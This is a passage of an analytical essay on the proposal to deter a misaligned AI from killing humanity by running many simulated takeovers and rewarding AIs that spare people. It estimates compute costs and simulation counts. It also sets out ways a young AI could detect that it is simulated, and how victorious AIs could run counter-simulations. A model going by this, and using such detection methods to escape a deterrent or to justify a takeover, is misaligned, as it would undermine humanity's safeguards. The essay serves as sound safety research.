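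The energy required rules this out, though the delay alone would not, because simulators can run a world as slowly as they like. If each update erases one bit at 2.7 kelvin, one simulated second uses up the mass of nearly six trillion suns. Vazza also considered much longer time steps of 10^−20 seconds, close to the shortest interval anyone has measured. The black hole would then need at most a few hours per simulated second, but ten simulated years would still use up the mass of more than seven billion suns.

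Vazza's totals are high partly because the Bekenstein bound gives the most information that a planet-sized region could hold, which is far more than the Earth contains. *Simulation Inferences* cites the cryptographer Ralph Merkle's upper estimate that describing an atom takes 100 bits. The Earth has about 1.3 × 10^50 atoms, so describing them all would take 1.3 × 10^52 bits, less than a billion-trillionth of Vazza's figure for a full-resolution Earth. Vazza acknowledged that a description can be much shorter than the maximum, and in earlier work he had captured the large-scale pattern of galaxies in about 4 × 10^16 bits. But he thought that a simulation without errors at any scale could not use much less than the maximum.

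Simulating every atom would still be hopeless. Atoms in a molecule vibrate so quickly that a simulation has to update each atom about 10^15 times per simulated second. At one operation per update, the planetary computer would need four million billion years to simulate one second of the Earth. Simulators therefore have to take shortcuts to simulate a takeover at all.

### Computing only what someone observes

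A program can delay a calculation until something needs the result, which programmers call lazy evaluation. Video games draw only what the player can see, and some generate new landscape as the player reaches it, so the map never runs out. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) expects superintelligent simulators to perfect such techniques, and he thinks Vazza missed the point by assuming a comprehensive simulation.

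*Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (Edge and Brown, 2026) is a commentary on Vazza's paper, published in the same journal. Edge and Brown object that simulators have to provide consistent experiences, which does not require computing the inside of the Earth while no one is probing it. They explain this objection further in Simulism's *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*.

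Vazza's neutrinos are a good test of this objection because they pass through the Earth. But the detector he relied on, IceCube at the South Pole, records only flashes of light in the ice around its sensors. Simulators could choose each neutrino's energy and direction at random, in the right proportions, and compute the flashes. They would need to know what share of neutrinos the planet absorbs from each direction, but they could look that up in a table. Vazza acknowledged in a footnote that simulators could give astronomers fake data with a modest amount of extra computing. This would probably also work for neutrino detectors.

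In the conclusion of *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (2025), Vazza accepted that physics sets no obvious limit on simulating one person's mind and making everything else a hallucination. But he argued that a shared, consistent world for many people "quickly escalates" into a detailed model of the Earth once they do experiments, though he did not calculate how quickly. In April 2026, posting on Mastodon as franco_vazza (2026), he stood by his result and said he had tested the versions of the hypothesis that physics can test.

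The computing needed should rise with the number of observations, not with the size of the planet. Suppose a young AI has ten billion cameras and other sensors, each delivering 10^8 bits per second, as much as Bostrom allowed for all of a person's senses. If simulators spend a million operations on each bit, they need 10^24 operations per simulated second. The planetary computer could produce ten years of this sensor data in less than a billionth of a second. *Astrophysical Constraints ... from a Biological Point of View*, a preprint that builds on Vazza's work, also proposes a simulation driven by events and observers, modelled on how living things process information.

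The risk is that details nobody observed may later prove inconsistent. An AI might seal a thermometer in a cave, come back a year later, and compare its record with the weather outside. Simulators could run a rough model of everything unobserved and make any new detail agree with it. They would also have to store everything they had already shown. Ten years of data from all those sensors is about 3 × 10^26 bits, which would fit in six kilograms of carbon at one bit per atom. Random events are easier to keep consistent. No one can predict when a particular radioactive atom will decay, so simulators can pick any moment that keeps the overall rate right.

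### Coarse physics and the cosmic-ray test

Simulators can also compute matter in bulk, as weather models do. A weather model divides the air into boxes, keeps one temperature, pressure and wind for each, and uses rough rules for whatever happens inside. If the simulators used boxes one metre wide instead of one millimetre, they would have a billion times fewer boxes and could update them a thousand times less often. Simulating the atmosphere would then take a trillion times less computing.

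Coarser simulation saves even more computing for the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together. Physicists simulate this force on a grid of points, in boxes a few femtometres wide (a femtometre is 10^−15 metres). Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012), in *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, report that the computing required grows roughly as *L*^5/*b*^6, where *L* is the width of the box and *b* is the distance between points. Doubling *b* therefore divides the computing by about 64.

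When the AI looks closely at something, simulators can switch to finer physics for that object alone. A cubic micrometre of water has about 10^11 atoms. Simulating it with 10^15 steps per simulated second and a thousand operations per atom at each step would take 10^29 operations per simulated second. A million microscopes, each examining a sample this size, would take 10^35. The planetary computer could simulate ten years of all these samples in about half a minute.

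Beane and colleagues worked out what traces a simulation's grid might leave. They assumed that the simulators used the simplest cubic grid, without the corrections that physicists now often add. On such a grid, a particle moving along an axis behaves slightly differently from one moving diagonally, and the difference grows as the particle's wavelength shrinks toward the distance between grid points. That distance also sets a maximum energy for any particle.

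The best place to look for these effects is in cosmic rays, the most energetic particles known. Ordinary physics limits their energy, because very fast protons lose energy when they collide with radiation left over from the big bang. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of alien technology, puts this limit at around 5 × 10^19 electronvolts. Cosmic rays become rarer at about the expected energy, which means the spacing of any grid must be no more than about 10^−12 femtometres. If the spacing were close to that maximum, the most energetic rays would arrive unevenly from across the sky, in a pattern with the symmetry of a cube. With a finer grid, the ordinary energy limit would hide the pattern. Beane and colleagues also derived limits on the grid spacing from the muon's magnetism and from the strength of electromagnetism, but the first was thousands of times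 weaker and the second hundreds of times weaker.

The test would only catch simulators who computed everything on one very fine grid. With points 10^−12 femtometres apart, a cubic metre would contain 10^81 of them, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Bostrom calls such a grid wildly wasteful and expects simulators to generate plausible observations from a crude model instead. Beane and colleagues thought that only the earliest simulations would lack the corrections that hide most traces of the grid. Still, they argued that simulators with finite resources must leave some space between grid points, so the people inside could in principle always discover the grid.

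A young AI is more likely to notice an inconsistency where the simulation switches between coarse and fine physics. For example, it might burn a weighed sample in a sealed container and find that the heat released does not quite match the amount predicted from the chemical bonds it had measured under a microscope. Simulators could reduce this risk by deriving the coarse rules from the fine ones and testing them against each other before the run.

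Quantum experiments are harder to fake. In 2017 the physicists Zohar Ringel and Dmitry Kovrizhin found that ordinary computers could not efficiently simulate certain quantum systems, and some reporters took this as proof that we are not in a simulation. According to Simulism, simulating a few hundred electrons would require a memory made of more atoms than the observable universe contains. Bostrom replies that simulators could use quantum computers or produce a result that only looked right. The second method would fail if the AI could check the result, so simulators would probably need quantum computers.

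### Starting on the eve of the takeover

A simulation of an AI takeover can begin a few years before the AI seizes power. Eight billion people living for ten years make up about a sixtieth of all the human life in Bostrom's estimate, so leaving out earlier history cuts the computation needed to simulate human brains by a factor of about sixty. The saving is much larger if the simulators would otherwise have let life evolve, because ten years is one part in 400 million of the time life has existed on Earth.

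The simulators then have to invent the past. An AI is unusually well placed to check that past for consistency, because its makers probably trained it on a large share of everything people have written. It could compare millions of letters, court records and weather reports with each other and with data from tree rings and ice cores. Documents invented separately might contradict one another in ways that real ones do not.

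Simulators could avoid most of the forgery by computing a single history in full, saving the state of the world shortly before the takeover, and starting many runs from that point with small changes. On Carlsmith's estimate for the brain, simulating every human life in history takes 1.5 × 10^35 operations. Divided among a million runs, this is 1.5 × 10^29 operations per run, about a hundredth of the number needed to run all of today's AI chips for ten years. No AI could notice that its run began from a saved state, because its past would be as consistent as the simulated physics that produced it.

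However, runs that split off late all have much the same AI. The deterrent has to work on AIs with many different aims, so the simulators would need to split the runs before developers settled the AI's design. They would probably also need several histories. They might save some work by starting from records of their own past.

### Reusing results

Hashlife, the method for skipping ahead in Conway's Game of Life, reuses results without error. It divides the grid into squares, each made of four smaller squares, and stores each distinct pattern only once. Nothing in the game can spread faster than one cell per step, so the contents of a square 1,024 cells wide determine what the 512-cell-wide square at its center will look like after 256 steps, whatever is outside it. Hashlife stores that result, and whenever the same pattern turns up again, it jumps 256 steps in a single lookup. Larger squares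 allow longer jumps.

The result is exactly what a step-by-step calculation would give, so there is no trace for anyone inside to find. But the method needs exact repetition, and a square that differs by a single cell counts as new. Computers repeat the same operations often enough for similar methods to be useful. *Simulation Inferences* gives the example of QEMU, a program that lets one kind of processor run software written for another. QEMU translates instructions in chunks and stores the translations, so it never translates the same chunk twice. Simulators could use this method for the AI's chips, but air, oceans and brains would rarely repeat exactly.

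Simulators could save more computation by reusing one result for many similar cases, such as one pattern of ripples for thousands of ponds. An AI with billions of images could search for duplicates. Random changes to each copy would defeat a simple search, but a careful statistical analysis might still reveal that all the ponds came from a few originals.

Reusing results between runs is safer. A million simulations could share the same rocks, fossils and star charts, and no AI could discover the repetition, because none would see another's world.

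### Simple programs in place of people

On Carlsmith's estimate, eight billion human brains take 8 × 10^24 operations per second. If simulators ran only a million people in full at any one time and used simple programs for everyone else, the brains would take up to 8,000 times less computing. Bostrom suggests that the simplified people could exist only while dealing with someone important, or could follow stored statistical patterns.

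An AI that controls the world can study as many of these extras as it likes. The extras would fail as market traders, for the reasons Soares gave, and the AI might find other signs, such as people who never learn anything new or who tell the same stories in the same words. Simulators could replace an extra with a full mind as soon as the AI took an interest in that person. But the new mind would have to match all the AI's records of what the extra had said and done, and its brain would have to look right in a scanner.

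Actors from outside the simulation would be more convincing, but they would save little or no computing, because each actor's mind takes computing too. One superintelligent program could play billions of roles, much as one language model can hold many conversations at once, but the AI might then notice that everyone in the world shared certain traits.

### A smaller cosmos

Going by Vazza's first two figures, the visible universe has more than 10^49 times as much information as the Earth. Simulators can leave out nearly all of it and draw the sky instead. If they recorded a thousand bits for each of the roughly two billion stars that astronomers have catalogued, the list would fit on an ordinary laptop. Simulism quotes the physicist Tom Campbell as saying, "Dots of light are cheap." Even Vazza thought that simulators could fake what space travellers see, for up to about a thousand travellers.

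The simulated sky has to be consistent. When a star explodes, the light, the neutrinos and the later changes in its spectrum must all fit the same explosion. Spacecraft make this harder because they can observe the same planet or star from a new angle, but if the AI has launched only a few, they add little computation. Matolcsi's rule against settling space early keeps the number of spacecraft small.

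Matolcsi suggested giving the AI a universe that really was small in some runs. This would save almost no computing, since a picture of a large universe takes hardly more computing than a picture of a small one. Doing this in every run would also be dangerous, because an AI in base reality could see billions of galaxies and conclude that its world was not one of the simulations.

### Editing what the AI sees and remembers

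Simulators control everything that reaches the AI, so they can alter an instrument's reading instead of computing what the instrument would have measured. They can also follow the AI's thoughts and prepare details before it looks for them. If this monitoring took a thousand operations for every one the AI performed, the planetary computer could monitor ten years of computation by all of today's AI chips in 13 billionths of a second. Bostrom notes that even human brains usually keep us from realizing we are dreaming, even though dreams are full of impossible events.

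If the AI does notice a flaw, the simulators can return to a saved state from before it noticed, fix the flaw, and continue. If this happened every month and they went back one day each time, the computing would increase by only about 3%. The AI would have no gap in its memory, because the saved state predates the discovery. The simulators would need to fix the flaw each time, because repeating the day until the AI failed to notice would select for unusually inattentive AIs, whose decisions might be poor evidence of what others would do.

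Deleting the AI's memory of a discovery without rewinding the simulation is riskier, because by the time the simulators act, the AI may have drawn other conclusions from the discovery and saved copies of it in many places.

### Real planets under a false sky

Matolcsi's fallback proposal, which uses real planets, would need none of these shortcuts. The physics, fossils, people and AI's chips would all be real, so the simulators would only have to fake the sky and hide the robots that kept watch.

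Each world would take at least one planet's worth of matter, a tenth of what Matolcsi would give an AI that complied. Lighting it for 4.5 billion years would add less than a hundred-thousandth to that mass. The Earth receives about 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, which an artificial lamp could supply for that long by fusing about 4 × 10^19 kilograms of hydrogen.

A society with telescopes and spacecraft could tell a lamp from a real sun, though, because the sun's gravity raises tides and holds the planets in orbit, and probes have flown close to it. A real sun has the mass of 333,000 Earths, which is 33,000 times the payment. The simulators could use an existing star with a suitable planet instead of building one, but they could not use that star for anything else during the simulation.

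A false sky also needs more material the farther away it is. The space probe Voyager 1 is now about 26 billion kilometres from Earth. A shell at that distance would need 1.4 Earths of material if it weighed one gram per square metre, and 1,400 Earths at one kilogram. The star would heat it to about 30 kelvin, so the builders would have to cool the inside to match the 2.7 kelvin of the real sky. They could build a much smaller shell if they intercepted every probe and forged its signals.

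Time is a bigger problem. It took about four billion years on Earth to get from the first life to AI, and simulators using real matter could not speed that process up. They also could not pause the world, undo a mistake, or start many runs from one saved state. Nobody knows how often life leads to a civilization that builds AI. If it happened on one planet in a thousand, each takeover would require, on average, a thousand planets and billions of years. Simulators could shorten the wait by stocking a planet with people and animals, but they would then have to fake its fossils and historical records using real rock and paper.

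Bostrom noticed a related difficulty while discussing a "terraformation argument", in which advanced civilizations seed planets with life. Unlike people in a computer simulation, the inhabitants could work out the universe's age, which would limit how many earlier civilizations could have had time to seed planets. Matolcsi's false sky could show the universe as it looked billions of years earlier. The inhabitants might still work out the true date from rocks, since half of any uranium-235 decays every 700 million years, so the builders would have to add more uranium-235 to hide it.

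All the people and animals on these planets would also be real, so Matolcsi's rule that everyone should end up glad to have existed would apply to billions of years of living things.

### Ranking the shortcuts

The table ranks the shortcuts for a computer simulation, starting with those that save the most for the least risk. The figures rely on the rough assumptions above.

| Shortcut | Saving | Risk that a young AI notices |
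|---|---|---|
| Computing only what someone observes | About 10^30-fold compared with following every atom, even with a million microscopes in use | Low, if simulators keep good records |
| Drawing the distant universe | Nearly everything beyond the planet | Low until the AI sends out many probes |
| Starting many runs from one saved history | Nearly all the computing for earlier history | Almost none |
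| Coarse physics with detail on demand | About a trillion-fold for the air | Moderate, where coarse and fine physics meet |
| Returning to a saved state | Little directly, but it makes other mistakes less harmful | Almost none |
| Exact reuse, as in Hashlife | Little for air, oceans and brains | None |
| Simple programs in place of people | Up to 8,000-fold on brains | High |
| Deleting memories | Little more than returning to a saved state | High |
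| A smaller universe in every run | Almost none | Very high, because it reveals base reality |

The riskier shortcuts near the bottom save little of the remaining computation. Once simulators compute only what someone observes, simulating a million microscopes takes 10^35 operations per simulated second, compared with 8 × 10^24 for everyone's brains. Replacing people with puppets would therefore reduce the total by less than a billionth. Simulators might still use puppets to avoid causing suffering.

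Simulators would also do well to vary even the low-risk shortcuts from run to run, so that no single check could expose every simulation.

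## How many simulations the plan needs

Shortcuts reduce the computing for each simulation, but the civilization also has to decide how many to run. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi leaves the number to the aligned civilization, which would choose it and the payment after working out how likely it had been to succeed. An AI that estimated humanity's chances should then think it was much more likely to be in a simulation than not, and should expect payments well above what it would lose by leaving people the Earth. Meeting the probability condition can take about a thousand times as many simulations as meeting the payment condition.

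### Counting takeovers

Let *p* be the chance that a civilization like ours aligns its AI, and let *N* be the number of takeovers that each successful civilization simulates. For every civilization that reaches this point, there are on average *pN* simulated takeovers and 1 − *p* real ones. An AI that gives every takeover equal weight should put its chance of being in a simulation at:

*pN* / (*pN* + 1 − *p*)

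Suppose *p* is 0.01. Out of 10,000 civilizations, 100 succeed and 9,900 lose control to an AI. If each successful civilization runs 100 simulations, there are 10,000 simulated takeovers, and an AI that has just taken over should think it slightly more likely than not that it is in one of them. To raise its confidence to 99%, each successful civilization would have to run 9,801 simulations.

Whether the AI should accept the offer also depends on the stakes. Let *R* be the payment for sparing people and *c* what the AI gives up by sparing them in base reality, both in planets. If the AI values planets linearly, so that ten are worth exactly ten times as much to it as one, it does better by accepting when:

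*pNR* > (1 − *p*)*c*

If *p* is 0.01 and 100 simulations each reward the AI with ten planets, the left side is 10. If sparing people means giving up one planet, the right side is 0.99. The offer is then about ten times as good as it has to be, even though the AI thinks its chance of being in a simulation is only about even. Ten simulations would be just enough, because the AI would then put that chance at 9.2%, slightly above the one in eleven (9.1%) at which a gain of ten planets balances a loss of one.

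These figures assume that the AI is certain it will be rewarded. One commenter, avturchin, guessed that a young AI would see only a 50% chance of future people keeping such a promise, which would double the minimum to 20 simulations.

### More simulations or larger payments

Dividing both sides of the condition by *p* gives *NR* > *c*(1 − *p*)/*p*. For an AI that values planets linearly, only the product of *N* and *R* matters. At *p* = 0.01, the civilization has to offer more than 99 planets in total for each planet the AI gives up. It could run one simulation that gives the AI 100 planets, ten that give ten each, or a hundred that give one each. The total rises with the odds against success, because each successful civilization has to make up for all the real takeovers in which nobody rewards the AI.

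Dividing the same planets among more simulations therefore requires more computing without changing the overall reward. Matolcsi would still run many simulations, because an AI might give more weight to its chance of being in one than to the size of an unlikely reward.

Offering an AI more planets does not reduce the number of simulations needed if the AI has a limited goal, such as surviving or finishing one calculation, because only its chance of achieving that goal matters to it. Under Matolcsi's terms, sparing people in a simulation raises this chance from at most 25% to 50%, a gain of at least 0.25. Suppose sparing them in base reality lowers the chance by 0.001, perhaps because the humans might someday interfere. The AI should then accept if 0.25*pN* exceeds 0.001(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of civilizations that avoid an AI takeover and *N* is the number of simulations each of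 them runs. If *p* is 0.01, one simulation each is enough. If *p* is one in ten billion, each must run 40 million.

The reward also has to be something the AI values. Matolcsi recognized that some AIs might want things the simulators could not allow, such as an AI whose great joy is hunting foxes. He would offer it 30 planets instead of ten, stocked with robot foxes that feel nothing, which the AI would find less authentic but still enjoy. He thought there might be no acceptable bargain with some AIs, and running more simulations would not deter those AIs.

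### AIs with many possible goals

The commenter quetzal_rainbow argued that the number of simulations would be impossibly large because the civilization would not know which AI to simulate. If it takes 100 bits to describe a misaligned AI, there are 2^100 possibilities. The comment puts this at about 10^33, so at ten planets for each, the total would be 10^34 planets. 2^100 is actually about 1.3 × 10^30, which lowers the total to 1.3 × 10^31 planets, but these would still contain more atoms than there are protons in the observable universe.

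In the same comment's example, a civilization uses its whole universe to run 10^29 simulations. Each AI would then put its chance of being in a simulation at 0.0001, so an offer of ten planets would have an expected value of 0.001 planets. With the correct value of 2^100, the AI could expect about 0.8 planets for each one it gave up, so the offer would fail only narrowly.

A larger mistake in the comparison is that it divides the simulations among all the possible AIs but treats one particular AI as certain to arise in base reality. Matolcsi replied that the civilization should draw AIs at random from those likely to arise. An AI with one particular goal would then seldom appear in a simulation, but it would be just as rare in base reality.

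Suppose a civilization is equally likely to build an AI with any of a thousand goals, half of all civilizations succeed at alignment, and each one that succeeds simulates ten AIs with goals drawn at random. Each successful civilization simulates at most ten of the thousand goals, but across many civilizations, an AI with any given goal, such as making paperclips, appears ten times in simulations for every time it appears in base reality. The ratio would still be ten to one with 2^100 goals.

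Matolcsi suggested using a quantum device to draw which AI goals to simulate. If quantum events produce many branches of reality, the successful civilization simulates every likely AI in one branch or another. If they don't, an AI that cannot know the result of the draw is still as uncertain whether the simulators chose its goal. Ryan Greenblatt thought neither simulations nor a multiverse was necessary if the AI chooses the policy that does best across all the situations it might have been in.

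The same exchange had taken place in LessWrong's 2010 discussion of Nelson's scheme. One commenter objected that nobody could promise to simulate every possible rogue AI, and another replied that the simulators only had to draw enough AIs at random from roughly the right mix. The response was that a rogue AI might want to calculate large prime numbers, the digits of pi, or any of the constants that interest individual mathematicians, so each such AI should still consider a simulation unlikely. Like quetzal_rainbow's comment, that response leaves out how rare each such AI would be in base reality. Someone else worried that a civilization might end up using all its resources to simulate the disasters it had avoided. Random drawing removes that risk, because the civilization can fix the number of simulations in advance, however many kinds of AI are possible.

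The mix of goals among simulated AIs has to roughly match the mix among real ones. If a fraction *b* of real AIs have a certain goal and a fraction *a* of simulated ones do, the condition for an AI with that goal becomes *apNR* > *b*(1 − *p*)*c*. When *a* and *b* are equal, they cancel. If the simulators drew paperclip AIs only a tenth as often as societies build them, deterring a paperclip AI that knew this would take ten times as many simulations, or a hundred instead of ten in the earlier example.

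### If success is extremely rare

Nate Soares questioned whether *p* is anywhere near 0.01. His argument uses the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which each possible outcome of an event happens in a separate branch of reality, and the branches have different weights. He pointed out that someone who gives humanity a 20% chance of succeeding might only be expressing ignorance about how hard alignment is, and need not think that 20% of the branches from here succeed. People may succeed in nearly every branch if alignment is easy, and in almost none if it is very hard.

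Soares asked what would follow if humanity were 75 even-odds quantum coincidences away from success. All 75 would go the right way in about one in 3.8 × 10^22 branches (2^−75). The civilization would have to offer more than 3.8 × 10^22 planets in total for each planet the AI gave up, or more than 3.8 × 10^21 simulations at ten planets per simulation. Each further coincidence doubles both numbers.

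Soares chose 75 because, by his rough calculation, survivors facing those odds could hand over all the matter in their universe and still struggle to get a single star for the people who lost. He did not mean it as an estimate. Matolcsi asks only for a planet, and the Earth's mass is about 1/333,000 of the Sun's. If the AI cares only about the amount of matter, the survivors could face about 18 more coincidences before getting one planet took everything they had.

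| Chance of success | Total payment for each planet the AI gives up | Simulations, at ten planets each | Simulations for a 99% chance of being in one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 planet | 1 | 99 |
| 1 in 100 | 99 planets | 10 | 9,801 |
| 1 in a million | 1 million planets | 100,000 | 99 million |
| 1 in 10 billion | 10 billion planets | 1 billion | 990 billion |
| 2^−75 | 3.8 × 10^22 planets | 3.8 × 10^21 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

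Greenblatt tried to show that *p* must be far larger than 2^−75 by considering Soares's work on AI safety. Suppose Soares thinks the risk of a takeover would be one in ten billion higher if he had never been born. If he thought his influence was much smaller, he might do better to work on something else. His birth depended on small physical accidents at his conception, which Greenblatt counted as about one bit of quantum chance some 35 years earlier. One bit of chance can therefore change humanity's prospects by at least one part in ten billion, and 75 bits should change them more.

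Greenblatt then applied the argument to the last ten years. Quantum chance can change the weather, the weather can affect whether Soares falls ill, and an illness might make him miss a week of work. A week is about a thousandth of a 20-year career, so on the same assumptions, missing one changes the risk by about one in ten trillion. Greenblatt called the argument messy and acknowledged that even one success in ten billion would make the bargain difficult.

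Matolcsi similarly argued that if all the effects of 50 years of quantum chance changed the odds by no more than 2^−75, nobody's career could change them more, and Soares would do more good by buying bed nets against malaria. Matolcsi also thought the world was too chaotic for such tiny odds. For example, a nuclear attack on Taiwan could halt chip development, or a country could legalize genetic enhancement and raise a generation better able to solve the problem.

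Soares answered that he would still try to save a fully deterministic universe as long as he didn't know its fate. He agreed that 75 coincidences would very likely be enough if they started 50 years ago, because they could change who was born. He guessed that saving a doomed Earth would take more than 75 if they started now, but he had not thought about it in detail. He thought the odds were far worse for people who could already hear the AI's factories approaching.

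Greenblatt's argument is strong evidence that the average chance of success across all the worlds we might be in is much higher than 2^−75. It is weaker evidence about the worlds where alignment is very hard. Soares said he is motivated by the worlds where the outcome is close, which are the only ones where his work could matter. In the other worlds, success could still be as rare as he suggested.

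### Which civilizations count

Part of the disagreement is about when to start counting. Soares started from the present, but Matolcsi saw no reason not to start 200 years ago. The simulators only have to resemble us closely enough that a proposal like Matolcsi's, made here, is evidence that they would make one too, so their recent history can differ from ours. Matolcsi thought most civilizations would be unsure about alignment before they succeeded at it, and so would have a reason to plan for failure.

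Soares saw a trade-off in including branches that separated from ours long ago. Doing so adds survivors, but those survivors have many more lost populations to rescue and less reason to care about ours. The formula already accounts for the number of lost populations, since *p* compares successes with failures across the whole group. Widening the group also makes it less certain that the survivors will care enough to spend resources on a rescue.

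Greenblatt widened the group further to include aliens. He imagined an agreement among all civilizations that look about as competent as ours, made before any of them knows its fate, that those that succeed will help those that fail. He understood Soares to put our chance of losing control at about 85%. Greenblatt thought that even if the facts about alignment were in the worst 10% of possibilities, more than one in a thousand of these civilizations would keep control. With *p* at 0.001 and ten planets per simulation, each successful civilization would need to run only 100 simulations to offset the loss of one planet.

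Soares doubted that the successes would be so evenly spread. A much more capable civilization might solve alignment while every civilization like ours fell far short. He compared humanity to a lifelong smoker with a large throat tumour who wants to join an insurance pool. People who have never smoked might give him money out of kindness, but they would not insure him on equal terms. Greenblatt replied that the smoker could have joined at age ten, before he started smoking. The comparison does not settle *p*, which depends on how much a civilization can learn about its own competence before it makes the agreement.

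Matolcsi suggested influencing the AI's estimate by including some simulations of people who were less coordinated and less prepared than the simulators had been. An AI in base reality that saw its makers blunder could then not conclude that every civilization was equally hopeless. As far as it knew, it might be in a simulation of an unusually incompetent society, run by a more capable one.

The deterrent is also stronger because the AI doesn't know how hard alignment is. A commenter, gb, pointed out that even if alignment were so hard that humans would never solve it, an AI would have to gather evidence to find that out. Suppose a young AI thinks there is a 10% chance that alignment is easy enough for nearly every civilization to succeed, and a 90% chance that it is so hard that almost none do. Nearly all the simulations exist if alignment is easy, and nearly all the real takeovers happen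 if it is hard. Until the AI knows which is true, it should use 0.1 for *p*, so a total reward of more than nine planets is enough to offset the loss of one. It should use 2^−75 only if it becomes convinced that alignment is hard.

Habryka replied that superintelligences negotiating with each other can take as long as they like to work things out. That is true of a mature AI, but Matolcsi wants the AI to make its commitment while it is young. A young AI might still work out how hard alignment is, since solving alignment is part of making a permanent commitment. If it correctly concluded that alignment was hard, it could rule out almost all the simulations, so tampering with its estimate would be most useful to the simulators in this case.

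### Whether the simulated histories match real ones

Random drawing also requires the simulators to know roughly which AIs arise in base reality. If Soares's original objection about the simulators' ignorance had been right, each bit of uncertainty about which histories really happen would have doubled the number of simulations needed, and 50 bits would have multiplied it by about 10^15.

Matolcsi answered that the AI is no better at telling which histories really happen. Suppose it knows only that evolved life succeeds half the time and runs two simulations whenever it succeeds. The formula then gives the AI a two-thirds chance of being in a simulation. Next it learns the strength of gravity on its planet, that its makers have two eyes, and the name of the CEO of the company that built it. Each fact was unlikely in advance, but the chance remains two-thirds if the AI cannot tell whether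 such facts are more typical of real worlds or simulated ones.

The argument went on so long that Matolcsi offered to bet $100 on how a panel of judges would decide it. Soares conceded while the two were working out the terms in private. He accepted that the simulators' ignorance does not make a simulation less real. The simulators live in a branch with substantial weight, and whatever they run there has that weight too, however many other histories they might have chosen. They could even wait for a real civilization nearby to build a misaligned AI and use that as their sample.

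Soares also accepted that even if the simulators' guesses were spread very widely, AIs that all take the offer would control more resources on average than AIs that all refuse. He accepted this only if the simulations were convincing and the simulated AIs had the same mix of goals as real ones.

Another commenter, dxu, still had doubts after the concession, because most of the histories that simulators find plausible may never happen in any branch. An ideal reasoner, able to tell a very good simulation from a perfect one, might therefore find itself in a history that physics produces but no simulators had chosen, and correctly conclude that it was in base reality. dxu acknowledged that real AIs could not make such fine distinctions and was unsure whether the argument applied to them.

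Soares agreed that it might be very hard to fool a superintelligence in this way, and that simulators who couldn't do so would get much less through trade, though trade with real AIs nearby would still be possible. But even a young AI that falls short of dxu's ideal reasoner could make the plan harder if it found one respect in which the simulators' histories reliably differed from real ones. If only one simulated history in a thousand looked like the AI's own, while real histories often did, the simulators would need about a thousand times as many simulations. An AI would struggle to find such a difference, since it has seen only one history and the simulators may have studied many.

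### Simulations run by the AI's side

Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, noted that an AI that had taken over and killed everyone could run its own simulations of societies about to build AI. In these simulations, an AI that ignored human interests would be free to pursue its goals. The simulations could be short and crude, as long as they fooled young AIs. If takeovers are much more common than successes, there would also be many more victorious AIs to share the work.

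If each victorious AI runs *K* opposing simulations, the chance of being in a simulation whose makers reward mercy becomes:

*pN* / (*pN* + (1 − *p*)(1 + *K*))

To restore this chance, the civilization has to multiply *N* by 1 + *K*. When *p* is 0.01, 9,801 simulations per success give a 99% chance without opposing simulations. Only 98 opposing simulations per victory would cut it to 50%, and the civilization would then need about 970,000 simulations per success to bring it back to 99%.

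But an AI that judges outcomes by its number of planets gains nothing from an opposing simulation unless somebody gives it planets there. If each opposing simulation gives *r* planets to an AI that refuses to spare people, the condition for accepting the civilization's offer becomes *pNR* > (1 − *p*)(*c* + *Kr*). To cancel the earlier offer of 100 simulations that give ten planets each, each victorious AI would have to give away about nine planets to save one. Matolcsi made this point in reply to Bushnaq. Running the simulations would take few resources compared with the planets given away, and the AIs would have trouble offering more than people who were willing to give up several planets to save the Earth.

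A victorious AI might not mind giving planets to copies of itself, since they would use the planets as it would. But if it wanted only paperclips, it would have turned those planets into paperclips anyway, so the promise of planets would give a young AI with the same goal no extra reason to refuse the civilization's offer.

Opposing simulations might be more effective with AIs that care only about their own survival, because a server is enough to reward them. Matolcsi considered an AI that conquers the universe, simulates its own youth many times, and lets every copy live forever. He did not know whether it would prefer this to handing power to a successor aligned with humanity. But he expected it to leave people alive on Earth, because that would take very few of its resources and would not stop it from running the copies.

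Bushnaq doubted that any number of simulations could improve on ordinary bargaining. If Alice would almost certainly win a fight with Bob over a pie, they may agree to give Bob a small slice in proportion to his chance of winning. Simulating the fight many times would not enlarge that slice. He estimated that the civilization would have to spend roughly *c*/*p* on simulations and payments. When *p* is small, this is nearly the same as the original formula's *c*(1 − *p*)/*p*. Greenblatt agreed that the slice would be small, but thought that a hundred-millionth of the expected resources would probably be enough to keep people alive.

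## The total cost against the resources of the reachable universe

The aligned civilization would give up a hundred-millionth of its resources, or roughly ten trillion planets. Whether it could spare that many depends partly on how many it could reach.

In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calculated how much of the universe we could reach, given that its expansion is speeding up. Distances between groups of galaxies will eventually double every 12 billion years, so a probe that left today for a distant enough galaxy would never arrive, even at almost the speed of light. The galaxies still within reach lie up to 16.5 billion light years away. Ord estimates there are about 20 billion of them, less than 5% of the galaxies in the observable universe.

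He estimates that they contain between 10^21 and 10^23 stars, with half the Sun's mass on average. The upper figure looks too high, because that many stars would weigh about 10^53 kilograms, which is Ord's total for everything in the region, including dark energy. *A Map of the Universe* separately estimates that radio signals from Earth will eventually pass 2 × 10^21 stars, which also favours the lower end.

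A probe moving at a constant fraction of light speed can reach that fraction of the distance light can, and the cube of that fraction of the volume. At 10% of light speed, a civilization could therefore reach only a thousandth of the galaxies that light could. The expansion of space also slows a coasting probe, which can cut its range by up to half. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) estimates that the matter within reach at half the speed of light includes 5.2 × 10^48 kilograms of stars and 7.5 × 10^45 kilograms of planets and other condensed matter. The second amount would make about 1.25 × 10^21 Earths. At 99% of light speed, both amounts would be 36 times as large.

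A cautious budget for the civilization is therefore 10^21 planets, counting each Earth mass as one planet. That is 125 billion planets for each of eight billion people.

Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a star gives off about 0.07% of its mass as light over its lifetime, so the stars within reach would supply about 3.2 × 10^62 joules. At 300 kelvin, Landauer's limit would allow about 10^80 operations with this energy, assuming each operation erases a thousand bits. A civilization might get much more energy by dropping matter into black holes. Ord notes that matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as light, more than 80 times the share a star gives off over its lifetime.

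### Waiting for a colder universe

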